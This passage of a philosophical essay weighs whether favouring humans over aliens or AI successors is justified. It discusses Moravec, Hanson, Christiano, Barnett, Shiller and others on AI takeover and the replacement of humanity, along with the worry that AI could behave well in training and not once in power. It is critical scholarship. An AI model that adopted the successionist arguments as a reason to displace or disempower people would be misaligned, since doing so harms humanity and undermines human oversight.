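If Kagan is right that the Superman case shows that people who seem to be speciesists are really personists, then most people don't prefer humans to equally capable aliens, and there is no such preference to justify or debunk.

Jaquet points out that Kagan is making an empirical claim, and that the experiments with Atlans count against it. He also asked people about two women with equally severe cognitive disabilities. Grace would have been a rational adult if nothing had gone wrong when she was an embryo, but Jane's genes meant she could never have been one. Kagan's modal personism implies that Grace matters much more, since only she could have been a person. Nobody Jaquet asked thought so, though the poll was informal.

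The philosopher Stijn Bruers has proposed a subtler explanation, that people use species as a quick guide to mental capacities, just as a doctor might use a patient's race to guess whether a heart drug will work without caring about race in itself. Jaquet replies that such a doctor would switch to a genetic test as soon as one predicted the drug's effect better than race does. He imagines glasses that make every rational, self-aware being glow. If people used species only as a guide to these capacities, they would buy the glasses and start treating humans who didn't glow as badly as they now treat pigs, and it's hard to believe that they would.

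Perhaps the habit has outlived its purpose, as when someone who learned as a child that snakes are dangerous goes on fearing harmless ones. Jaquet thinks it more likely that people discriminate against animals because they see them as outsiders. However the habit began, he says, favouring humans for being human is speciesism in the descriptive sense.

Jaquet thinks that people who cite intelligence are usually rationalizing. *We are the Earthworms! Aliens Using 3R on Humans*, a small interview study, illustrates this. Researchers asked professionals in animal research to imagine aliens experimenting on humans under the rules that humans apply to animal experiments. One participant felt that humans were too sophisticated for the rules to apply directly, but couldn't pinpoint why. Others simply appealed to being human.

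Jaquet is right that capacities don't explain everything, but he overstates this when he writes that most participants would save the human regardless of mental abilities. In the version where Atlans typically have advanced minds, the average answer was to toss a coin between a human with a basic mind and an Atlan with an advanced one. Among participants who considered a human rescuer choosing between a human and an equally capable Atlan, 43% wanted a coin toss, as Kagan would predict, so he seems to be right about a large minority. The others do favour humans as such, and they can't defend this by citing capacities that the aliens share.

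### Would we feel this way in any case?

Surveys can show that people favour humans, but not that they are right to. In the blog post *The Psychology of Speciesism*, Caviola reports that people who discriminate more strongly by species tend to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia, but notes that such findings are purely descriptive. The findings also concern attitudes to animals, and someone who cares deeply about pigs may still want humans to have the thousand stars.

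Critics can raise a more general doubt about the preference by asking where it comes from:

1. Natural selection would have led humans to favour their own group whether or not this was justified.
2. If people would have an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that they have it is no evidence that it is justified.
3. So the fact that people favour humans is no evidence that they are justified in doing so.

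A bathroom scale that is stuck at 70 kilograms may be right about someone's weight, but she learns nothing by standing on it.

The first premise is plausible but not established. Caviola and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own group helped our ancestors to stay safe and cooperate, but admit that there is little direct evidence about how this led to a preference for humans. Our ancestors' groups were far smaller than humanity and never encountered aliens, so a preference for the whole species would be a side effect of loyalties that evolved for smaller groups. If people partly learn the preference, as the results with children suggest, natural selection is only part of the explanation. But children can learn unjustified attitudes from adults as easily as justified ones, so this does little to restore the preference as evidence.

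An argument that works against favouring humans over animals may fail for aliens. Hopster describes Jaquet's argument that people devalue animals to ease their discomfort about eating them. People don't eat Atlans, so this discomfort can't explain why they put humans first. But Jaquet also discusses suspicion of outsiders, which could explain it.

The usual reply is that love of one's children also has an evolutionary origin. Evolution would have favored parents who put their own children first whether or not they were justified in doing so, because parents who neglected their children left fewer descendants. *Why I am not a successionist*, a blog post against letting AI replace humanity, accepts that a preference for one's own kind is hardwired by biology, and compares it to preferring one's family over strangers with similar traits. On this view, an evolutionary origin no more discredits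 love of humanity than it does love of family.

This shows that we can't dismiss an attitude just because it evolved. But hostility to other races may also come from an evolved tendency to favour one's own group, so we can't tell from a shared origin whether loyalty to the species is more like parental love or more like racism. We have better grounds for trusting parental love, because the responsibility and bond of raising a child help to justify it. A defender of the human future needs a similar justification beyond the feeling itself. Shared history and unfinished projects provide only a weak one, and aliens could come to share both.

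The debunking argument may also count against impartialists. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people evolved a desire to look fair because others cooperate more readily with people who seem fair. That might explain why so many participants wanted to toss a coin. If so, an impartialist who sets aside the feeling that humans come first should also set aside the feeling that everyone counts equally, and rely on an argument such as Hare's.

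The debunking argument most weakens the belief that humans matter more in an absolute sense. Atlans who evolved in groups would probably feel just as sure that Atlans matter more. We couldn't both be right, and neither side could settle the question by appealing to its feelings. The argument is weaker against loyalty, because a person can be loyal to humanity without believing that she has detected any special value in it. On Williams's account of reasons, her loyalty can give her a reason regardless of what caused the loyalty. But the argument does mean that she can't cite the strength of her feeling as evidence that others ought to share it.

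A preference utilitarian would also give weight to people's preferences in themselves, not only as evidence. A wish can have an evolutionary explanation and still count, as a taste for sweet food does. If two possible civilizations would be equally good and neither exists yet, the wishes of people alive now could be enough reason to choose the human one. But they would outweigh only a small advantage on the alien side. If each of eight billion people's wishes counted for a thousandth of a good life, together they would offset only eight million additional alien lives, out of a trillion.

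## Are AI successors more like aliens or more like children?

Suppose that a third civilization could settle the thousand stars. Its members would be a trillion artificial minds descended from systems that people built on Earth, and their lives would be as good as those of the humans or the aliens. Nobody knows whether machines can have good lives, but if we stipulate that all three civilizations have the same capacity for welfare, they differ only in their relationship to us. We can also assume that people on Earth go on living safely whichever civilization settles the stars.

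### Six ties and three candidates

Defenders of the human future have appealed to several different ties, and AI successors have some of them.

| Ground for favouring humans | Human descendants | Aliens | AI successors | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species membership | Yes, until they evolve into something else | No | No | Humans, with AI and aliens level |
| Shared biological history | Yes | No | No | Humans, with AI and aliens level |
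| Shared culture | Yes at first, perhaps only traces later | Only if they learned it from us | Yes at first, perhaps only traces later | Humans and AI, then aliens |
| Having been made by us | Yes, by birth and upbringing | No | Yes, by design and training | Humans and AI, then aliens |
| Shared values | Probably at first | Only by coincidence or convergence | Depends on how people build them | No fixed order |
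| Existing now | No, if they are distant | Perhaps | No | Living aliens, with the others level |

Someone who favours humans because of biology has to treat AI successors and aliens alike, since neither shares an ancestor with us. If she had to choose between them, her view would give her no reason to prefer an AI civilization that spoke Portuguese and had read Darwin to an alien one that had never heard of Earth. She may also find it hard to say where humans end and machines begin. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine replacing a person's brain bit by bit with artificial parts that do the same job, and use the case to argue that a wholly artificial being could have the same rights as a human. If the person were somebody's daughter, it would be just as hard to say when she stopped being his daughter.

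Partiality based on shared culture gives a very different ranking. AI systems that learned from human books could carry on our languages, sciences and jokes, so someone with this kind of partiality should prefer them to aliens who know nothing about us. She may even have to prefer them to some humans, such as descendants a million years from now who had forgotten everything we wrote while a line of machines still performed Shakespeare.

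Things we make usually inherit some of our culture, but they don't have to. Suppose people run a simulation in which intelligent creatures evolve without ever learning that Earth exists. We would have made these creatures, but they would share none of our culture. Now suppose there are also aliens who live by what they read in Earth's libraries. Anyone who feels closer to the aliens than to the simulated creatures must care more about whether others inherit our culture than about whether we made them.

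If priority goes to beings that already exist, living aliens come ahead of AI successors. Cohen's conservatism about value, which holds that we have reason to preserve existing things of value, supports the same ranking. AI systems exist today, but a civilization of artificial minds does not. If a valuable one came to exist, conservatives of Cohen's kind would have a reason to preserve it too.

If neither the aliens nor the AI successors exist yet, every tie in the table is at least as strong for the AI successors as for the aliens, except perhaps shared values. So someone who would rather leave the future to aliens than to AI successors can't be relying on kinship. She may doubt that the AI successors would care about the right things or feel anything at all, or she may object to how they would come to power.

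### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early and influential argument that AI systems are our offspring. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a world in which humanity has lost its place to "its own artificial progeny". Humans pass on both their genes and a growing culture, which they store in nervous systems, libraries and computers. For now, this culture depends on biological people. Moravec expected that machines would eventually be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and that culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next without needing us or our DNA.

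*Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of the sequel, *Robot*, describes the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". Moravec thinks we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute. He suggests that we could arrange for "tame" superintelligences to support us for a while, as some grown-up children support their elderly parents, but he thinks the future belongs to "wild" ones that we can't constrain. In a passage from the book that AbeBooks quotes, he calls intelligent machines the children of our minds partly because they will share our goals and values. This fits awkwardly with his prediction about wild superintelligences, since nobody can count on those machines to share our goals and values.

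The economist Robin Hanson borrowed Moravec's phrase in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). Hanson thinks that people who compare future AI to an alien invasion are applying the wrong instinct. Evolution made us wary of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside us, but it generally favours instincts to help our descendants, even very different ones. He argues that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants":

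1. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA.
3. People are giving AI systems human tendencies, such as laughter, friendship and a love of liberty, and these systems will tend to pass them on to the systems they build.
4. So AI systems will carry your genes, and are your descendants.

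In the blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson insists that he is using "descendants" as a technical term from the general theory of Darwinian selection. If your novel leads other people to write similar ones, those authors and their books are your descendants. If you kick some pebbles and they knock others in the same direction, the pebbles they hit are your descendants too. One reader objected that very few evolutionary biologists would use the word this way. Another asked why we should *care* about having AI descendants. The second question is more serious, because if even a pebble can be your descendant, being your descendant isn't enough reason for you to be loyal to something.

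Hanson agrees that the pebbles aren't worth much. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of your features, most need your support, do the least harm to your other descendants and are likely to spread widely. AI successors may inherit many of our features and spread widely. But machines far more capable than us would hardly need our support, and machines that pushed humans aside would do great harm to our other descendants.

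He also says that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring your own generation over later ones. But natural selection can at most explain why people have certain instincts. It doesn't give them a reason to act on them, or to spread their genes as widely as possible. If it did, every healthy man would have a strong reason to donate as much sperm as clinics would accept.

Hanson's analogy with space travel is more persuasive. He imagines someone who wants to forbid people to leave Earth, in case space people eventually outnumber Earth people and kill them. Hanson replies that, before anyone has left, both groups are our future descendants, and we have no general evolutionary reason to favor either one. He allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less well suited to space than other people's. In the AI case, this exception covers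 nearly everyone. A couple might have grandchildren on Mars, but those grandchildren won't be machines unless people transfer their minds into computers, as Moravec expected many of our descendants to do.

Critics also doubt that AI systems would stay as close to us as biological descendants would. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts an exchange in which a questioner tells Hanson that some human values change a lot but core ones, such as happiness, change little, and that she suspects an AI could have any values at all. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. In *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, Hanson claims that we differ greatly even from our ancestors of a thousand years ago, though one reader replied, "I just don't see it." Even if Hanson is right about our ancestors, the variety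 of human cultures shows only how far minds with human brains can drift, and other kinds of mind might drift much further.

Even if AI systems are our children, humanity has other children too. Jaquet thought that a mother would be wrong to favour her biological child over her adopted one because of the biological tie. She would be just as wrong to leave everything to the adopted one. Kinship can therefore justify favouring AI successors over aliens, and perhaps giving them equal standing with human descendants, but it can't show that humans should bow out. To show that, Moravec would have to argue that the machines would make better use of the future, and an alien civilization that made better use of it would have the same claim.

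### Does a duty of care make them our heirs?

Schwitzgebel and Garza offer a better reason to think that AI systems could have a special claim on us. They discuss AI with humanlike reasoning and a humanlike capacity for joy and suffering. To challenge the idea that we could end such beings' lives whenever we liked because they would owe us their existence, Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead, and tells the robot that it should be thankful for the time it has had.

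Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the AI's owner to Ana and Vijay, who decide on their son's ninth birthday that they would rather buy a boat than go on supporting him. They can't easily find anyone else to look after him, so they kill him painlessly. The parents point out that he had eight happy years, and that they would never have had him if they had known they would be paying until he was eighteen, but this is obviously no excuse. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that deciding to create a humanlike AI would be about as serious and irrevocable as deciding to have a child.

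Schwitzgebel and Garza think that anyone who creates an AI capable of joy and suffering owes it at least a fair chance of a satisfactory life. The creator would also choose many of its features, perhaps including how happy it normally feels, and would share responsibility for its joy and suffering. They think the relationship between employer and employee is usually too weak a model for this. Parenthood fits better when the AI depends on someone who shapes it as it grows. If a person has nearly total control over an AI and its surroundings, as they might over a conscious mind in a simulated world, the best comparison may be the relationship between a god and a creature. They think each of these relationships involves obligations beyond those we normally have to human strangers.

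A duty to care for AI systems doesn't imply a reason to want them to succeed us. Schwitzgebel and Garza open their paper with the monster in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, who tells his creator, Victor Frankenstein, "I ought to be thy Adam". The monster later asks for a mate. Victor begins to make one but destroys her, partly because he fears that the couple's children would endanger humanity. A reader may think that Victor owed the monster a companion, or at least some kindness, without thinking he should have wanted monsters to succeed humanity.

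The duty to care for those we create begins only once they exist. People who decide not to have children aren't neglecting anybody, and neither are people who decide not to build AI successors. The duty is also limited to giving the created being a good life. A couple who adopt a boy owe him love and an education, but not a world in which his descendants outnumber everyone else's.

The duty of care does affect the choice between AI systems and aliens if both already exist. Suppose a thousand artificial minds and a thousand aliens need a new home, and the only one available has room for a thousand and would benefit either group equally. The people who made the artificial minds have a special reason to help them first, as parents have to help their own children. But if a thousand human children also need the home, their parents have the same kind of reason to help them. The duty therefore supports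 giving AI systems a fair share of the future alongside humans, but it doesn't support giving them all of it.

Treating AI systems as our children could also make them less like us. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, want humanlike AI to be free to explore values other than those we might impose. They particularly worry that people will build AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its creators. But the more freedom we give AI systems, the less certain we can be that they will keep our values. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and making them a threat to humanity. Someone who prefers AI successors to aliens because we made them and because they would share our values may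 have to give up one reason to keep the other.

### The case that they are strangers

The comparison with parenthood also weakens when we ask who the parents are. Millions of people wrote the text that companies use to train language models, but very few of them decided what the models would be like. Someone whose old recipes and forum posts ended up in the training data is in much the same position as Egan, the sperm donor who claimed a share in Imani's good life. The engineers are more like Djamila, who brought Imani up, but they train models so that a company can sell the models' services, and most parents don't raise a child for that reason.

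A reader of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* observed that people rarely care about descendants just for being descendants. They care about particular people they know, and about humanity because humans share traits such as the capacity for humanlike experience. Another wrote that AI systems would have brains and bodies that don't work like ours and "might as well be alien invaders".

Paul Christiano compared AI successors to corporations in a 2018 post, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later analysed. He was asking when we should be happy for an unaligned AI, meaning one that isn't trying to do what humans want, to control the universe. People who say we should be happy with whatever our AI descendants choose are thinking of them as children, but Christiano thought corporations were just as accurate a comparison. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe and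 pursue its own strange equivalent of profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything. He didn't think either comparison could settle the question.

Christiano also warned against confusing concern for an AI's welfare with approval of its aims. A boy's happiness matters a great deal even if he would make a terrible prime minister. Christiano expected the confusion to become dangerous because people will be able to design AI systems to seem sympathetic. A machine with PepsiCo's aims might seem more human than humans do, and anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster.

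Christiano has more sympathy for aliens. He finds the golden rule very compelling, and helps people who can do nothing for him because he would want their help if their positions were reversed. For much the same reason, he would hesitate to let the people of Earth benefit by harming the people of Alpha Centauri. An unaligned AI might be in a similar position, since we have power over it only because we got here first. If it came from exactly the same range of possible civilizations as humanity did, he would find the argument for handing over control extremely compelling, at least if the alternative was a serious risk of extinction.

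To show that some unaligned AIs could meet this condition, Christiano imagined simulating Earth until evolution produced a civilization slightly less advanced than ours, then giving it control of the real world. If every civilization did this, they would swap homes, which seemed to him much better than each running a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilizations would take a new home without giving up their old one, so he proposed first checking whether the simulated civilization would do the same for others. He called the plan completely insane and used it only to make a philosophical point.

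The golden rule may not extend to the AI that companies build. We can imagine being a species that evolved, built a civilization and then had to decide whether to trust its successors, because we are one. It's much harder to say what it would mean to trade places with a system that a company trained to sell soft drinks, or whether that system would ever have helped us. Christiano said only that an AI's origins almost certainly differ from ours, and that this makes the situation very confusing. But in his argument, the simulated civilization has a claim because it resembles evolved aliens, whereas Moravec thought machines had a claim because they resemble our children.

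Christiano defined a "good successor" as an AI he would rather hand control to than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. He was mainly considering the rest of the universe and setting aside what happens to people on Earth. Suppose an aligned AI would lead to a human future worth 100 units and extinction would leave nothing. The gamble is then worth 90, so an AI successor whose future was also worth 100 would qualify. Someone who multiplied the value of the human future by 1.1 would value the gamble at 99 and still prefer the AI successor. She would prefer the gamble only if she multiplied the value of the human future by more than about 1.11.

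If we stipulate equal flourishing, a small preference for humans isn't enough to justify Christiano's gamble. His own doubts were about whether a real AI would flourish in any way that matters. He guessed that the value of what unaligned AIs do for themselves might make up for 25% of what we would lose by failing to build an aligned one, though he thought further reflection could reduce this to nothing or raise it above 90%. On his guess, the average unaligned AI would produce a future worth about 25 units and fail the test badly. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that people who expect unaligned AI to have alien or random preferences often rely on the stereotype of a machine that wants only paperclips. AI systems that learn enough from human culture may be less alien than this stereotype suggests.

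### Minds that may feel nothing

In practice, we may have to make these choices without knowing whether AI systems have any welfare. Schwitzgebel, in *Humanlike*, predicts that within five to thirty years people will create AI systems that might, "but only might", deserve humanlike rights. In *The Full Rights Dilemma*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that we may do such systems terrible wrongs if we don't treat them as persons, but that if we do, we may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice. In one of his examples with Garza, a cute robot that feels nothing and a human stranger fall off a boat. A passenger saves the robot because it cries so convincingly for help, and the stranger drowns.

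In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) review three recent books, by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, that argue for giving animals and AI more moral consideration, and ask what would follow if we took some familiar principles at face value. Many philosophers think that beings with at least a human capacity for conscious practical deliberation deserve rights at least equal to ours, and it isn't unreasonable to predict that AI systems will soon have that capacity. If both claims are true and the AI systems are numerous, their interests could outweigh ours wherever the two conflict.

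This conclusion may hold even under uncertainty. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong wonder whether Sebo's principles would allow a world in which a moderate number of humans live modestly as janitors and maintenance workers on a planet covered with server farms. In their example, the servers have only a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissfully happy minds. The expected number of happy minds is still a trillion, about 125 times the number of people alive today. Someone who simply multiplies probabilities by numbers would therefore have a strong reason to keep the servers running, even if humans had to sacrifice a great deal.

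Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also find it suspiciously self-serving to hold that humans are just above the threshold for the highest moral status and that no machine could cross a higher threshold. If our rationality and emotional depth place us above animals, machines with more of both might rank above us. Perhaps, they write, we have a duty to prioritize creating such beings, "after which we can bow out." Moravec used the same phrase, but his reason was that the machines would be our children. The reason they consider is that the machines would be better than us, which could equally be true of aliens.

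To correct for human bias, they imagine a visitor from space who knows our science and our range of ethical views, and who has to balance the interests of everyone on Earth. They doubt that the visitor would give humans the priority that a panel of human citizens would. This is a good way to find out what impartial morality requires, but it leaves out every reason that depends on personal ties, because the visitor has no children here, built none of the machines and belongs to no human community. Sebo allows for some of these reasons, including special relationships and a greater ability to help those nearby. These reasons can favour AI systems as well as humans, since people may have a closer relationship with a machine they built than with a stranger in another country.

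Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that common principles threaten humanity's priority, but one is tempted to conclude that humans don't deserve the priority they usually get, while the other is more inclined to revise any principle that implies this. Weak partiality for humanity would do little to settle their disagreement, because weighting each human at 1.1 makes eight billion people count as 8.8 billion, still far fewer than a trillion machines. Someone who wants to protect humans needs to appeal to rights that numbers can't override, and if the machines are persons, they would have those rights too.

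## Does opposition to AI replacing humanity depend on favouring our species?

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

In the summer of 2015, Elon Musk and Larry Page, who was then running Google, argued about AI late into the night at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was a guest, describes the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Page sometimes called Musk "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon instead of carbon.

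Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, whose sources include two of the guests, add that Page expected humans to merge with machines eventually. Many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources, and the best would win. (Accounts differ on the date. Fortune (2023) follows Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which has the two men falling out at a birthday party in 2013.)

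Musk gave a starker version under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page supposedly answered "that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", and called Musk a speciesist for objecting (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*). Neither earlier account includes that answer. Musk also had a reason to make it sound dramatic, because he was telling the court that OpenAI existed only because Page had called him a speciesist. The jury rejected his lawsuit in May (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

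On Tegmark's account, Page's charge doesn't fit what Musk was asking. Someone who worries that newcomers will destroy everything we care about could have the same worry about carbon-based aliens or a human army. Page had also told Tegmark over dinner that evening that whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. But if the machines felt nothing, refusing to let them replace us would not be unfair to anyone. Tegmark says that consciousness is irrelevant to AI risk, but he means that a machine can harm us whether or not it is conscious, just as a driverless car can hit you whether or not it feels anything. Consciousness would still matter greatly to the value of a future that contained only machines.

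### Barnett's argument about delay

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, has made a more careful version of the charge. He was addressing effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of them want to delay advanced AI for the sake of safety, and he sets out their usual case like this:

1. A catastrophe that ended humanity's prospects would destroy nearly all future value, whereas a delay would only postpone that value a little. Even a tiny reduction in the risk is therefore worth a long delay.
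2. Delaying AI would reduce the risk, because researchers would have more time to make it safe and governments more time to regulate it.
3. So we should delay AI.

Barnett objects to the first premise. An asteroid that killed all complex life on Earth would leave no later civilization, but AI systems that killed or permanently disempowered humanity might go on to build one across the galaxy. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally should want to know how good that civilization would be, and Barnett says advocates of delay rarely offer evidence that it would be worse than ours. He concludes that their case rests on an unstated preference for the human species as a category.

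Barnett doesn't rule out impartial arguments for delay, such as that AI systems won't be conscious or that they will cause enormous suffering. He also thinks it would be terrible for everyone alive to die. But he says that if we care about people alive today, we have to count those who will die waiting for medicine that AI might provide. In his example, AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects, and a ten-year pause would halve that risk. If AI could have saved the 68 million people who die each year, the pause would result in 680 million deaths, about 8.3% of the world's population, to reduce everyone's risk of dying in such a catastrophe by one percentage point.

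This assumes that AI would save everyone who would otherwise die, starting from the first day of the pause, which is very generous to AI. If we still accept the figures, we can work out how much worse an AI civilization would have to be for an impartial judge to favour the pause. Let the lives of everyone alive today count as 1 unit and humanity's future as 100, and let *r* be the value of an AI civilization as a proportion of the human one. The pause loses 0.083 units. It gains 0.01 units for living people and 0.01 × 100(1 − *r*) for the future. If *r* is 1, the gain is only 0.01 and the pause is a mistake. If *r* is 0.9, the gain is 0.11 and the pause is worthwhile. The gain equals the loss when *r* is about 0.93, or about 0.99999 if the future is worth a million units instead of a hundred.

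So an impartial person can support delay if she expects AI civilizations to be even slightly worse than ours on average, without thinking they would be worthless. The same arithmetic also helps Barnett, because an impartial person who expected them to be slightly better would have to oppose delay. The impartial case for delay therefore depends on an estimate that, if Barnett is right, people seldom defend.

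### Is pessimism about AI a form of partiality?

Some commenters thought Barnett had put the burden of proof in the wrong place. One said that he was making a very strong claim in holding that an AI civilization would have comparable moral value, and that he couldn't establish it by accusing doubters of speciesism. Barnett answered that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilization might be far better or far worse than ours. If he has no more reason to expect one than the other, *r* may average 1.

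Other commenters thought we do have such a reason, because people share genes and a culture with the next generation and so can expect it to care about much of what they care about. They have no such assurance about AI. Barnett replied that AI systems will learn from human data. He also suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see whether they still sound fair. This is a good test for anyone who wants the future to have human values merely because they are ours, but it is a weaker challenge to someone who wants the future to contain friendship and happiness, and would want this even if only North Americans had them.

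In another online exchange with Barnett, a commenter compared three societies that might take over the future:

- humans very much like us
- humans who care only about making as many paperclips as possible, and whose descendants always will
- aliens who differ from us in almost every way, but who feel pain and pleasure and are about as altruistic and as thoughtful about morality as we are

The commenter would be almost equally happy with the first society and the aliens, and quite unhappy with the paperclip-making humans. If the aliens were considerably more altruistic than we are, the commenter would prefer them to humans like us. Someone who ranks the societies this way isn't favouring a species, and can still oppose an AI takeover because AI systems might have bad values.

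Barnett replied that people are irrationally inclined to believe that humans, or evolved beings in general, are more ethical than AI systems, and he counted this bias as partiality too. People do sometimes show partiality in their beliefs, as when a father is certain that his son didn't start a fight. But a pessimist about AI is biased only if she believes more than her evidence supports, and Barnett would have to show this by arguing about the evidence. Calling her a speciesist doesn't show it, especially if she is more hopeful about aliens than about AI.

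Barnett's other challenge is harder to answer. He is partial to his family, his friends and many other living people, but not to humanity as such. Every generation dies and loses control to the next, so he doubts that replacement by AI would be much worse than replacement by future humans. He compares someone who cares more about the survival of the species than about its living members to a nationalist who cares more about the nation than about the people in it.

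The comparison with generations leaves out how the change happens. Parents usually die after their children have grown up, and the children don't kill them to take their property. One commenter added that we inherited obligations from earlier people and owe something to later ones, so we have no right to trade away the next generation's influence to AI systems. But Barnett's question would remain if the AI systems waited for us to die of old age and nobody wanted to have children. Explaining why it mattered that humans came next would then require appealing to some kind of loyalty.

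Barnett doubts that most people have much of this loyalty. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens colonize the world. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and then dies in pain, and an unrelated set of humans replaces them. He suspects that most people would choose the utopia, even though it ends with human extinction. They probably would, but the utopia also gives everyone a hundred good years instead of two terrible ones. People could choose it and still be loyal to their species, just as a woman could save her own life instead of her village's church and still love the church. To find out whether people care who comes next, we would have to offer them the hundred good years in both cases and vary only the successors.

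### Should we make way for something better?

The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017). He argued that if we can give future generations a much better world with a comparatively small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do it. We may one day be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose, and they could have better lives than humans. Shiller concluded that we should then engineer our own extinction so that these beings could have the planet's resources.

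His argument depends on the successors' lives being much better than ours. If their lives would be only as good, his principle gives us no reason to make way. The principle also applies regardless of who made the successors, so it would equally require us to make way for an alien species that would have much better lives on Earth than our descendants would, if we could do so while sacrificing little.

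A reader can reject the conclusion without any loyalty to the species by denying that the harm would be small. Many living people want children and grandchildren. If we stopped having children, the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after them, unless machines did it. Most people would probably also find it distressing to spend their lives preparing for humanity's end. These harms fall on individuals, and they would be just as great if we were making way for aliens.

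In an August 2026 post, *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, JKM extends the charge of bias beyond delay, arguing that effective altruists who work on the far future put too much emphasis on keeping humans alive, keeping them in power and giving AI systems human values. JKM guesses that humanity has done more harm than good so far, because of the immense suffering on factory farms, and that humans might spread such farms to other stars. JKM also cites Tom Davidson's suggestion that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, since current AI systems are in some ways nicer than people. JKM admits that this is contentious and that an AI that is nice in training might not stay nice once it had power.

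JKM wants effective altruists to give far more attention to the welfare of digital minds and to improving the future if we survive. The post doesn't recommend replacing humanity. JKM also separates the fear of control by AI from the fear that AI will concentrate wealth and power in a few people's hands, and that those people could become tyrants. The reason for separating them is that an impartialist can share the second fear whatever she thinks of humans in general.

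One commenter, NickLaing, replied that he was very happy for longtermists to have a special bias towards humans and didn't think it was very hidden. He suggested two schools of thought, one openly serving human interests and one trying to be completely impartial. JKM had expected some people to say that the usual priorities were impartial after all, and found that claim plausible. JKM was more disappointed to see people openly defend favouring humans, and asked, "if EA can't be impartial, then who can?"

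NickLaing's answer has the advantage of honesty. Someone who chose a project because it helps humans misleads donors if she tells them it does the most good for everyone. But being open about partiality doesn't settle how much extra weight humans may have. An openly partial school could give humans a weight of 1.1 or ignore digital minds altogether, and the second would be much harder to defend. The two schools would also sometimes have to agree, for example on whether to build a particular AI system, because it can't be built for only one of them.

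### The family reply

Nina Panickssery defends open partiality in *Why I am not a successionist*. She agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to AI successors because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family. She wouldn't kill or sterilize her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she thinks successionists are asking humanity to accept something similar. If extinction were nearly inevitable, she would understand wanting to leave a worthy AI behind, but she objects to choosing extinction.

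Much of our horror at her example doesn't depend on whose family it is, since it would also be wrong to kill or sterilize a stranger's family to make room for happier people. To find the part that depends on partiality, suppose that your brothers and sisters all freely decide not to have children, while another family on the street has many. You may well be sorry that your family is coming to an end. But the other family hasn't wronged you, and few people would think that you could ask your sister to have a child she didn't want.

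Panickssery accepts some large changes. She has no objection to what she describes as the evolution of chimps into humans, and she would accept a similarly gradual change in humanity if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas gradually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She might even accept a perfectly accurate simulation in which her family lived and evolved at enormous speed, as long as everyone in it had an equally real life.

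These examples suggest that Panickssery isn't partial to a species. When chimps become humans, one species gives way to another, and she doesn't mind. She wants a line of parents and children to continue without anyone pushing them aside. The llamas, however good they are, don't belong to the chimps' line, just as aliens and AI systems that companies build separately from us don't belong to ours. But people who replaced parts of their own brains over many generations might end up as machines without breaking the line. On her view, a civilization of such machines could have a better claim to be ours than one of biological humans whom scientists assembled from scratch on another planet.

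A commenter on the post thought we might create beings that people would love more than they love other humans. If we did, the comparison with family would support partiality towards those beings too. Panickssery could still reply that people who come to love a new friend don't usually agree to the disappearance of their own children.

### Objections that would also apply to aliens

People can oppose replacement by AI without any loyalty to our species. One can test an objection by imagining that an alien civilization replaces us instead. If the objection is just as strong against the aliens, and a neutral observer could also make it, it doesn't depend on the successors being machines or on our being human.

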